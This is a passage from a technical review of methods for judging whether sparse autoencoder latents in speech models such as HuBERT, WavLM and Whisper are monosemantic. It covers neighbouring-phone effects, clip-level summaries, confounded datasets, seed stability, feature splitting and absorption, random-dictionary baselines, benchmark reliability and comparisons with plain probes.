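where $r$ is the activation at the centre of the current phone. They did this for eight phonological features and five positions, from two phones back to two phones ahead. Vectors for different positions were nearly at right angles, so a model can represent "the current phone is voiced" and "the previous phone is voiced" without confusing them. The vectors became shorter with distance from the current phone.

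Right angles alone are weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03. The relations between features are stronger evidence, because they were similar at every position. For example, the vectors for "high" and "low" vowels pointed in opposite directions each time.

Another test tracked WavLM's activations over five frames on either side of TIMIT's hand-marked boundaries. Before a boundary, the activations were more similar to the vector for the next phone's feature. After it, they were more similar to the vector for the current phone's feature. On average, the two similarity curves crossed at the marked boundary. This suggests that the model organises context by phones rather than by a fixed number of milliseconds, although individual boundaries can be less clear than the average.

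Choi and colleagues did not train SAEs, so we don't yet know whether SAEs learn latents for neighbouring phones. Some probably do, because almost every frame of speech has a previous and a next phone, and an SAE has to reconstruct the part of the activation that encodes them. Bharadwaj and colleagues use this information in their phone segmenter, which predicts the previous phone's features from the current frame with a linear regression and uses the result as one of its cues for finding boundaries.

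### A latent for the previous phone

A latent that is active throughout whichever phone follows /s/ is fully described by "the previous phone was /s/", but it can look polysemantic if its active frames are labelled only by the current phone. In an invented sample, 30% of those frames are /t/, 45% are spread over ten vowels, 15% are pauses and 10% are other consonants. No phoneme accounts for half of the frames, and stops, vowels and silence do not form a natural class.

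The remedy is to test labels at several positions in time. One can give each frame the label from a fixed number of milliseconds earlier, or the label of the previous phone, however long ago that phone was. The table shows the precision of our latent for /s/ under both methods, assuming /s/ lasts 100 ms.

| Source of the label | Following phone lasts 80 ms | Following phone lasts 160 ms |
|---|---|---|
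| Same frame | 0 | 0 |
| 40 ms earlier | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 80 ms earlier | 1 | 0.50 |
| 120 ms earlier | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Previous phone | 1 | 1 |

No fixed offset works for every phone length, so labels by phone position are the better choice for HuBERT and WavLM, given the results of Choi and colleagues. Fixed offsets are still useful for detecting a constant delay in the latent or the alignment.

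Because some sounds often occur together, a latent that responds only to the current phone can also score well for a neighbouring one. If 20% of /t/ frames come after /s/, compared with 6% of all frames, an ordinary /t/ latent has a lift of 3.3 for "the previous phone was /s/". To tell whether a latent responds to /t/ or to a preceding /s/, one can check whether it is active on /t/ after other sounds, and on other sounds after /s/. Testing more positions also makes a chance match more likely. With 39 phonemes and five positions, each latent has 195 possible labels, so researchers should choose the label on one set of recordings and measure precision on another.

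An apparent neighbour effect may come from a cue in the sound itself. To check this, the truncation method used to measure effective context could be applied to single latents. If a latent for lip rounding stays active on the [s] of "soon" after the vowel is cut away, it is probably responding to the [s]. If it becomes inactive, the model must have taken the information from the vowel.

### Latents for the start and end of speech

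Some latents mark an event in time rather than a kind of sound. Aparin and colleagues found two of them in HuBERT's eleventh layer, one for the start of speech (number 3249) and one for the end (number 3081). They searched latents that were active much more often on speech than on music or other sounds. For each one, they averaged one-second excerpts of the spectrum around its active frames. This average should have little energy before its centre and much more after it if the latent marks the start of speech, and the reverse if it marks the end. Similar latents appeared in several layers of HuBERT and Whisper.

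The SAE encodes each frame separately, so a latent can mark the end of speech only if the frame's activation contains information about the silence around it. Phoneme labels cannot identify such a latent, because speech can start or end with almost any phoneme. For a latent that marks the start of speech, the natural test measures the time from each of its activations to the nearest start. Precision is then the share of activations within, say, 40 ms of a start, and recall is the share of starts within 40 ms of an activation. Aparin and colleagues show examples of the alignment but do not report precision or recall.

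Results from this test also need to be compared with chance. If speech starts once every three seconds, fewer than 3% of random activations will be within 40 ms of a start. *Beyond Deep Learning* puts word boundaries 200 to 500 ms apart, so between 16% and 40% of random activations would be that close to one. The averaged spectra also can't fully separate the start of speech from the start of a word, since many words follow a short pause. Testing words with no pause before them would distinguish the two.

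The reference times must also be accurate. Chu and colleagues found that Whisper's word timestamps are about 150 ms early on average. A latent that fired exactly when speech started would therefore appear about 150 ms late against these timestamps and would almost always fail the test.

Context can also affect when a latent becomes active. Aparin and colleagues compared latents with brain activity and found correlations with almost no delay, although the brain needs time to process sound. They explain that HuBERT and Whisper use the audio on both sides of a frame, so a latent may become active only at the end of a word or sound, when the brain has already had time to respond to its beginning.

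### One number for a whole clip

To test a latent against a label for a whole recording, such as accent, researchers must summarise its activity over time, and the choice of summary can decide whether the latent passes. An invented example uses two latents and ten-second clips of 500 frames each. The cough latent has the value 5 during a 0.4-second cough, and a stray value of 2 in a single frame of clips without a cough. The accent latent averages 1 when active and never exceeds 2, but is active three times as often in Scottish speech as in other speech.

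| Summary | Cough latent: with cough / without | Accent latent: Scottish / other |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames active | 4% / 0.2% | 30% / 10% |
| Active at least once | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| Highest value | 5 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| Mean value | 0.2 / 0.004 | 0.3 / 0.1 |

Scored frame by frame, with equal numbers of each kind of clip, the cough latent has a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 1. The accent latent has a precision of 0.75 but a recall of only 0.30. This low recall isn't a fault in the latent, because the label "Scottish" covers every frame of the recording, including pauses and sounds in which the accent isn't audible.

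Taking the highest value identifies the cough but makes the accent latent look useless. The mean works for the accent, but it can't distinguish a clip with one cough from a clip with a faint hum that activates the cough latent at 0.2 throughout. In a one-minute recording, the mean for a single cough falls to 0.03. Averaging before the SAE, as in the accent study in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, makes the problem worse because the SAE may never learn a latent for the cough.

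Koriagin and colleagues described latents using one-second clips. This works well for a cough, which fits entirely within a clip. For an accent, one second holds only two or three words, so the describing model may name a vowel or a word instead of the accent. The clips are also too coarse for very brief events. Koriagin and colleagues note that they can't tell when a sound starts within a 40 ms token.

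The choice of summary also affects which of Whisper's layers seem to specialise in speech. Aparin and colleagues found that the share of speech latents rose from the sixth layer to the seventh when they counted frames, but fell sharply when they counted recordings in which a latent was active at least once. They suggest that some layers encode speech more locally. This may be true, but the second method would not count a latent as a speech latent if it was briefly active in every recording, however strongly it preferred speech.

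### Voices, texts and microphones that vary together

Even a good summary can't separate two properties that always occur together in the recordings. Aparin and colleagues tested five accents, with 1,500 recordings of each, from the VCTK collection, in which each speaker has one accent. If five people each contributed a fifth of the recordings for an accent, a latent that detected one person's voice would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 for that accent, and five such latents, one per person, would cover it completely. Tests on new speakers would show that these latents detect individual voices rather than the accent, but Aparin and colleagues do not mention keeping training and test speakers apart.

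Audiobooks cause a similar problem because each reader usually reads different chapters. If only one reader's chapters contain the word "whale", a latent for that word will look like a latent for that reader's voice.

All the data for a category can also come from one source. In the comparison of speech, music and other sounds, all the music came from one collection, MTG-Jamendo, while speech and other sounds came from six collections each. A latent that responded to this collection's mastering or compression would count as a music latent. Testing the latents on a second music collection would be an easy way to rule this out.

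Matched recordings solve the problem by changing one property while keeping the others fixed. All 630 speakers in TIMIT read the same two sentences, so differences between their recordings of a sentence can't come from the words. In ESD, the dataset Aparin and colleagues used for emotions, the same speakers read the same sentences in five emotions. But speaking speed also varies with emotion, so researchers still need to align each recording separately before comparing phones.

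To isolate the effect of recording conditions, one can process the same recording in several ways. Chu and colleagues tested aligners this way with noise, music, other voices and simulated rooms, and *Where Words Begin and End* did so with a simulated telephone line. The same method would work well for latents, because the speaker and words stay the same and the phone boundaries from the clean version mostly still apply, which avoids the larger alignment errors on noisy audio. If a latent for /s/ stops activating when the telephone line is added, it depends on more than the phoneme. It may be responding to the high frequencies in [s], most of which telephone lines remove.

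Synthetic speech makes it possible to combine every voice with every text. Koriagin and colleagues used such a grid to measure the effects of steering, but it could also help researchers find out what makes a latent active. If $a_{vt}$ is the latent's average value when voice $v$ reads text $t$, we can write

$$a_{vt} = \mu + \alpha_v + \beta_t + \varepsilon_{vt}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_v$ the effect of the voice, $\beta_t$ the effect of the text and $\varepsilon_{vt}$ what remains. For a speaker latent, most of the variation should come from $\alpha_v$, and for a phoneme latent from $\beta_t$. A large remainder would suggest that the latent responds to particular combinations, such as one speaker's way of pronouncing a vowel.

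A speech generator that copies a voice from a short recording may also copy the room and the microphone, so these would still vary with the voice. Generated speech may also contain artefacts that a latent could respond to, or lack the sloppy pronunciations of real conversation. A latent that passes a test on a synthetic grid should therefore also pass on real speakers whose recordings were not used to select it.

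## Comparisons across training runs, dictionary sizes and random baselines

A latent could pass all of these tests, on new speakers and in noise, and still not be a unit of the speech model. It might not reappear if researchers retrained the SAE from a different random start, or several narrower latents might replace it in a larger dictionary. The sounds it separates might also differ so much in the audio that almost any set of directions would separate them, which researchers can check by replacing trained weights with random ones.

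### Latents that return in a second run

Aparin and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on HuBERT from a different random start and compared the frames on which the latents are active. If $A_k$ is the set of active frames of latent $k$ in the first SAE, and $B_m$ that of latent $m$ in the second, their overlap is

$$\chi(k, m) = \frac{|A_k \cap B_m|}{|A_k \cup B_m|}$$

Latent $k$ has a counterpart if its overlap with at least one latent in the second SAE exceeds 0.5. The seed match rate is the share of latents with a counterpart.

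This rule is fairly strict. If two latents are active equally often and share a proportion $s$ of their active frames, their overlap is $s/(2-s)$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $s$ is above two thirds. Two unrelated latents, each active on a random 0.8% of frames, would have an overlap of about 0.004, so chance matches should be rare except among latents with very few active frames.

The table gives the published counts as percentages of the 6,144 latents. "Halfway" compares the finished SAE with the same SAE after half its training. The last three columns use read speech.

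| Layer | HuBERT, second run: speech | Music | Other sounds | HuBERT, halfway | Whisper, halfway | HuBERT against Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 7% | 25% | 21% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 29% | 25% | 23% | 41% | 32% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 48% | 41% | 37% | 59% | 26% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 70% | 55% | 44% | 82% | 61% | 2.0% |
| 12 | 51% | 37% | 30% | 71% | 76% | 2.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, over 50% of latents recur. On speech, this is true at layers 10 and 12 but not at the three earlier layers. On music, it is true only at layer 10, and on other sounds it is not true at any layer. The percentages may understate stability, because a latent that is never active on the test recordings can't have a counterpart. If 1,500 of the latents at layer 12 were inactive on the speech recordings, 68% of the rest would have counterparts.

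The layer 1 SAE was probably still far from convergence. Three quarters of its final latents had no counterpart in the same SAE halfway through training, so longer training might raise its low match rate across seeds.

Aparin and colleagues report no second run for Whisper, only the comparison with the halfway point. In HuBERT, that comparison gave match rates 11 to 20 points higher than the comparison with a second run, so Whisper's match rates between seeds are probably lower than its figures in the table. Whisper's early layers also contain more near-duplicates. Between 12% and 13% of latents at layers 1, 4 and 7 overlap by more than 0.5 with another latent in the same SAE, compared with under 4% at layer 12.

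HuBERT and Whisper share at most 3% of their latents by this measure, but the measure is sensitive to timing. If two latents are active for $L$ frames at each occurrence of a sound and one starts $d$ frames later, their overlap is $(L-d)/(L+d)$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $L$ is more than $3d$. Two latents for the same four-frame phone would therefore match with a delay of one frame but not two. The models may share more concepts than this measure detects, but a latent found in HuBERT can't be assumed to exist in Whisper.

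### Which latents fail to return

With only one second run, we can't tell which latents are reliable. A rate of 51% could mean that half the latents return every time and the others never do, or that every latent has about an even chance in each run. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, distinguished these cases by training 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a similar decoder direction:

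$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{r=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_j \cos\left(w_i, w_j^{(r)}\right) \geq 0.7\right]$$

The average was about 0.75. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. If speech SAEs behave the same way, three or four extra runs would be enough to identify most of the unreliable latents.

In GPT-2, the stable latents were also more important. They were active on 0.44% of tokens, compared with 0.18% for unstable latents. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, and removing the stable ones still did much more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned word fragments far more often for unstable latents than for stable ones (39% against 11%), and mentioned phrases more often for stable latents.

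The unstable latents' directions differed between runs, but together they spanned much the same part of the activation space, so they were not simply noise. In speech, tiling could produce this pattern, with each latent covering one band of a continuous feature such as pitch. Suppose two SAEs each divide an octave into twelve one-semitone bands, but one SAE's boundaries are shifted by half a semitone relative to the other's. Each latent then shares half its active frames with each of two latents in the other run, which gives an overlap (intersection over union) of only one third. The seed match rate would be zero, although both SAEs represent pitch equally well.

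Stability also depends on how many latents may be active at once ($k$). *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents were stable across runs with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and almost none with $k = 256$. Aparin and colleagues used $k = 50$, but Guta and colleagues used 256 in their SAEs for WavLM and SPEAR, so stability in those SAEs may be far lower than the HuBERT rates. Retraining isn't always necessary to identify stable latents. With $k = 64$, six statistics from a single run predicted them with an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone.

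A latent that appears in every run can still be polysemantic. If the activations for [p] and [g] were close together, every run might produce one latent for both sounds.

### Splitting and absorption

One latent in a small dictionary may become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have a single latent for fricatives such as /s/, /z/ and /f/. A larger one might have a latent for each of these phonemes, and a still larger one might separate /s/ before rounded vowels from other instances of /s/. According to *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026), feature splitting happens because SAE training doesn't specify which level of a hierarchy latents should represent.

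All of these latents could be monosemantic, so precision and recall can't tell us which dictionary size is right. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may be no right size. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of that work, latents change with dictionary size and can be merged across dictionaries, so they aren't "canonical units", meaning a single correct set of parts that make up a model's activations. A claim such as "HuBERT has a fricative feature" should therefore rest on more than one dictionary size.

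Absorption is a more awkward problem because it can leave a gap in an otherwise good latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the known faults of SAEs and credits its description to a 2025 paper by Chanin and colleagues. Suppose a speech model represents /s/ as the sum of a fricative direction $f$ and a direction $s$ specific to /s/. As in the example of [b], the limit on active latents favours a single /s/ latent with the direction $f + s$ over a general fricative latent plus a second latent. The fricative latent then activates on /z/, /f/ and the other fricatives, but not on /s/.

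If a fricative latent fires only on fricatives but misses every /s/, and /s/ fills 6,200 of 15,000 fricative frames, its precision is still 1 but its recall drops from 1 to 0.59. A latent that randomly missed 41% of every fricative would have the same precision and recall. Measuring recall separately for each phoneme would distinguish the two, since the first latent would score 0 on /s/ and 1 on every other fricative. Setting the first latent to zero would leave every /s/ unchanged, so a researcher might wrongly conclude from this ablation that the model doesn't treat /s/ as a fricative.

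Comparing decoder directions across runs may not reveal absorption either. If $f$ and $s$ have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between $f + s$ and $f$ is 0.71, just above the GPT-2 study's threshold of 0.7. A latent for /s/ that has absorbed the fricative direction could therefore count as a match for a general fricative latent in another run.

Aparin and colleagues compared their two dictionary widths by reconstruction quality and number of active latents, neither of which measures splitting. Measuring it would require checking whether the frames on which each latent in the narrow dictionary is active divide among several latents in the wide one. Their count of near-duplicates doesn't measure splitting either, because the parts of a split latent are active on different frames. Splitting might partly explain why they had to delete 1,152 latents to erase the letter "A". Absorption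 would be even easier to measure, since forced alignment already provides the counts needed to calculate recall by phoneme.

### What random dictionaries can do

If an SAE had recovered the speech model's own features, its latents should do much better than latents with random directions. Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so recovery is hard to test directly. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. The features ranged in frequency from about one sample in 16 to one in 300,000. Four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features, and the other three, including BatchTopK, recovered 7% to 9%.

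The recovered features were almost all common ones. If an SAE found exactly the most common 9% of features, the cut-off in this design would be a feature present in about 2.6% of samples. That 9% accounts for about 59% of all feature activity, which largely explains how reconstruction can look good when most features are missing. In speech, a fairly common consonant takes up about 2.6% of frames, while sneezes and rare phonemes take up far less. The artificial features may have been more crowded than HuBERT's, and their directions were random, so the cut-off for real speech could be much lower. Still, Aparin and colleagues used the same type of SAE, BatchTopK, on HuBERT and Whisper, and an explained variance of 0.71 would not alarm readers of a paper.

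Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B with three versions whose weights were partly random. One had fixed random decoder directions, drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. Another had fixed random encoder directions. In the third, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table shows averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents.

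| Version | Explained variance | Accuracy of best single latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The accuracy column is for two-way classification of concepts such as topic or sentiment, so guessing gives 0.5. The causal editing score averages one score for changing a chosen fact (such as the country Paris is in) and another for leaving other facts unchanged.

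Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the random baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across the models and layers they tested, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. The best baseline also depended on the measure. A random decoder came close on classification, but its editing score of 0.55 is barely above the 0.5 that an edit that changes nothing would get (0 for the first part of the score and 1 for the second).

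The version that stays close to its random start still has plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can be written as $0.8r + 0.6u$, where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a direction at right angles to it that training can choose freely. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This version's good results show that latents can be useful without pointing exactly along a feature, but they don't show that the directions of latents are unimportant.

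The descriptions of latents cast the most doubt on claims of monosemanticity. A language model given these descriptions predicted whether a latent was active with an accuracy of 0.90 for the trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the version close to its random start. Even with a random encoder, where training can change a latent's threshold but not what it responds to, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

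### The same control for satellite images

Benson and colleagues applied this kind of control to the image similarity score that Faisal and colleagues later adapted to sound. They used SAEs on satellite data. A latent that was equally active everywhere would score 0.262. On the AlphaEarth data set, trained SAEs averaged 0.463 to 0.472, and an SAE with a fixed random decoder reached 0.437. The random decoder therefore achieved 83% to 87% of the trained SAEs' gain over 0.262. On the Tessera data set, it achieved 64% to 66% of the gain.

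The trained SAEs scored higher on average than the random ones in every comparison, so training contributed to the score. But most of the score on AlphaEarth came from the code being sparse, whether or not the dictionary was trained. The highest score of any latent was even less informative, because it did not reliably distinguish trained from random dictionaries. This is another reason to be cautious about the audio scores of Faisal and colleagues, who report only maxima.

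Benson and colleagues also counted how many of 20 concept groups each latent matched, with a match requiring an AUROC of at least 0.65. The random decoder did as well as the trained one, with 89% of its latents matching at most one group, compared with 88%. Sparsity explains this result, because a latent that is active on a share $r$ of a class and on nothing else has an AUROC of $0.5 + r/2$, and so must be active on at least 30% of the class to match. Most sparse latents are active on less than that and match no group, which makes them look specific. The decoders did differ in reconstruction, where the random one left 22% of the variance on AlphaEarth unexplained and training reduced this to 2.7%.

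### Random baselines for speech

Speech may be especially prone to this problem because phonemes already form clusters in the activations. Suppose there are 40 equally common phonemes with bell-shaped distributions, and a latent points in a random direction and is active on the top 0.8% of frames. If the phonemes' averages along this direction are spread three times as widely as the frames within a phoneme, the latent would have a precision of roughly 0.8 for one phoneme. If the two spreads were equal, its precision would still be about a third, more than ten times the phoneme's share of all frames. So high precision for /s/ isn't enough to show that training found a special direction for it.

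A separate control is to train an ordinary SAE on the activations of a speech model whose weights have been left random. According to Benson and colleagues, Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs on randomly initialised Transformers score about as well as SAEs on trained ones. HuBERT's first layers filter the waveform, and even random filters will respond differently to the high-pitched hiss of [s] and the low hum of [m], so an SAE on an untrained HuBERT would quite possibly have a latent for hissing sounds. A similar latent in the trained HuBERT would still be just as selective, but it would be weak evidence of what HuBERT learned.

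Controls with random decoder directions and untrained models also complement retraining. Random decoder directions would not recur from one seed to the next, so a high seed match rate is good evidence against a purely random dictionary. The matching latents could still reflect structure that was already in the audio, because an SAE on an untrained model might find the same hiss in every run.

Speech researchers have used other baselines. Aparin and colleagues found that their highest-ranked latents carried more information about accent than randomly chosen ones, and they take this as confirmation that the latents encode meaningful structure. But a random dictionary would probably show the same difference, since some of its latents would also be more informative than others. Guta and colleagues compared their separated groups of latents with an ordinary SAE and with unmodified WavLM activations,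 but not with an untrained encoder or a frozen dictionary. A frozen dictionary would require at most one extra training run, and researchers could then report its precision, recall and description scores next to those of the trained SAE.

### Doubts about the benchmarks

Researchers often compare the quality of dictionaries using SAEBench, a suite of tests for language-model SAEs. Aparin and colleagues modelled their evaluation on it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its measures by repeating them on the same SAE, tracking them through training, and, where possible, applying them to artificial data with known features.

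Two measures, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed. The first starts with a classifier that has learned a false association, such as that all doctors are men, and tests whether deleting latents for gender corrects it. The second deletes the latents most important for one label and checks whether this harms that label's classifier more than the classifiers for other labels. With 500 latents deleted, both scores got worse as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. When Chanin repeated targeted probe perturbation on the same SAE with 50 deletions, the standard deviation of the scores was 23% of their average.

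Aparin and colleagues tried to erase the spoken letter "A" while preserving other vowels, in an experiment similar in design to targeted probe perturbation. However, they used it to describe one dictionary rather than rank several, and they retrained their classifiers after each deletion. It would still be sensible to repeat the experiment with other seeds and on a half-trained SAE before drawing strong conclusions from the number of latents deleted.

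The most reliable measure was a version of sparse probing that covers 113 data sets instead of five. Its results varied by only about 0.2% between repetitions, but it also had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. On 12 SAEs that differed in one setting and in their random start, only seven of 34 scores clearly separated the settings, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. A speech study that compares two dictionaries with one seed each could easily favor one by chance. Random dictionaries can also do well on a repeatable score, as the single-latent classification results showed.

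### Latents compared with plain probes

If the aim is to detect a known concept, the obvious alternative to an SAE is a probe trained directly on the activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on language models under conditions where the researchers expected SAEs to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and a change in the data between training and testing. SAE probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to a combination of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results.

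In a rough comparison using figures from Guta and colleagues, a classifier on WavLM's activations picked the right speaker out of 700 for 74.9% of podcast recordings, compared with 60.8% for one on the code of an ordinary SAE. The phone error rate was 28.8% with the activations and 30.9% with the SAE. Emotion recognition was nearly the same, at 59.7% and 58.9%. On audiobooks, speaker identification was slightly better with the SAE code, at 100% against 97.4%. The figures for the activations come from a separate evaluation, so small differences mean little, but the results show no general advantage for the SAE.

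This is a fair argument against using SAEs as detectors, but a weaker one against the claim that latents are monosemantic, because a probe can combine hundreds of coordinates that mean nothing individually. A good probe would outperform a latent with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.4, but a person could still learn something by looking at when that latent is active.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

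A probe needs labels, so it can only find what a researcher already thought to look for. Defenders of SAEs can reply that latents are most useful for discovering unknown structure, and that they don't need to be canonical for this purpose. A latent that appears in only one run can still draw attention to a real pattern. The latents for the start and end of speech in HuBERT are a modest example of discovering structure this way, since the researchers found them without labels for either event.

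The hypothesis then needs a test that doesn't depend on the latent. Benson and colleagues report an appealing finding that failed such a test. They picked three latents that seemed to divide woody vegetation into tropical, dry-savanna and boreal types. 80% of the 2,000 places where the tropical latent was most active had a rainforest climate. But a random decoder also produced latents that were concentrated in the matching climates. In a stricter test, the latents' division of forests matched vegetation maps no better than random divisions into compact regions did, so the latents may have marked parts of the world rather than kinds of forest.

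A speech latent could mislead in the same way by marking a group of speakers or one set of recordings. If a latent seems to pick out creaky voice at the ends of sentences, a researcher could ask phoneticians to label creak in new recordings without seeing the latent's values. The researcher could then check whether the latent predicts those labels for speakers who weren't used to choose it. If it does, the discovery is valid even if no other SAE contains that latent. But to justify the SAE as a method of discovery, the researcher would also have to show that its latents lead to more such successes than a random dictionary's, for the same amount of listening.
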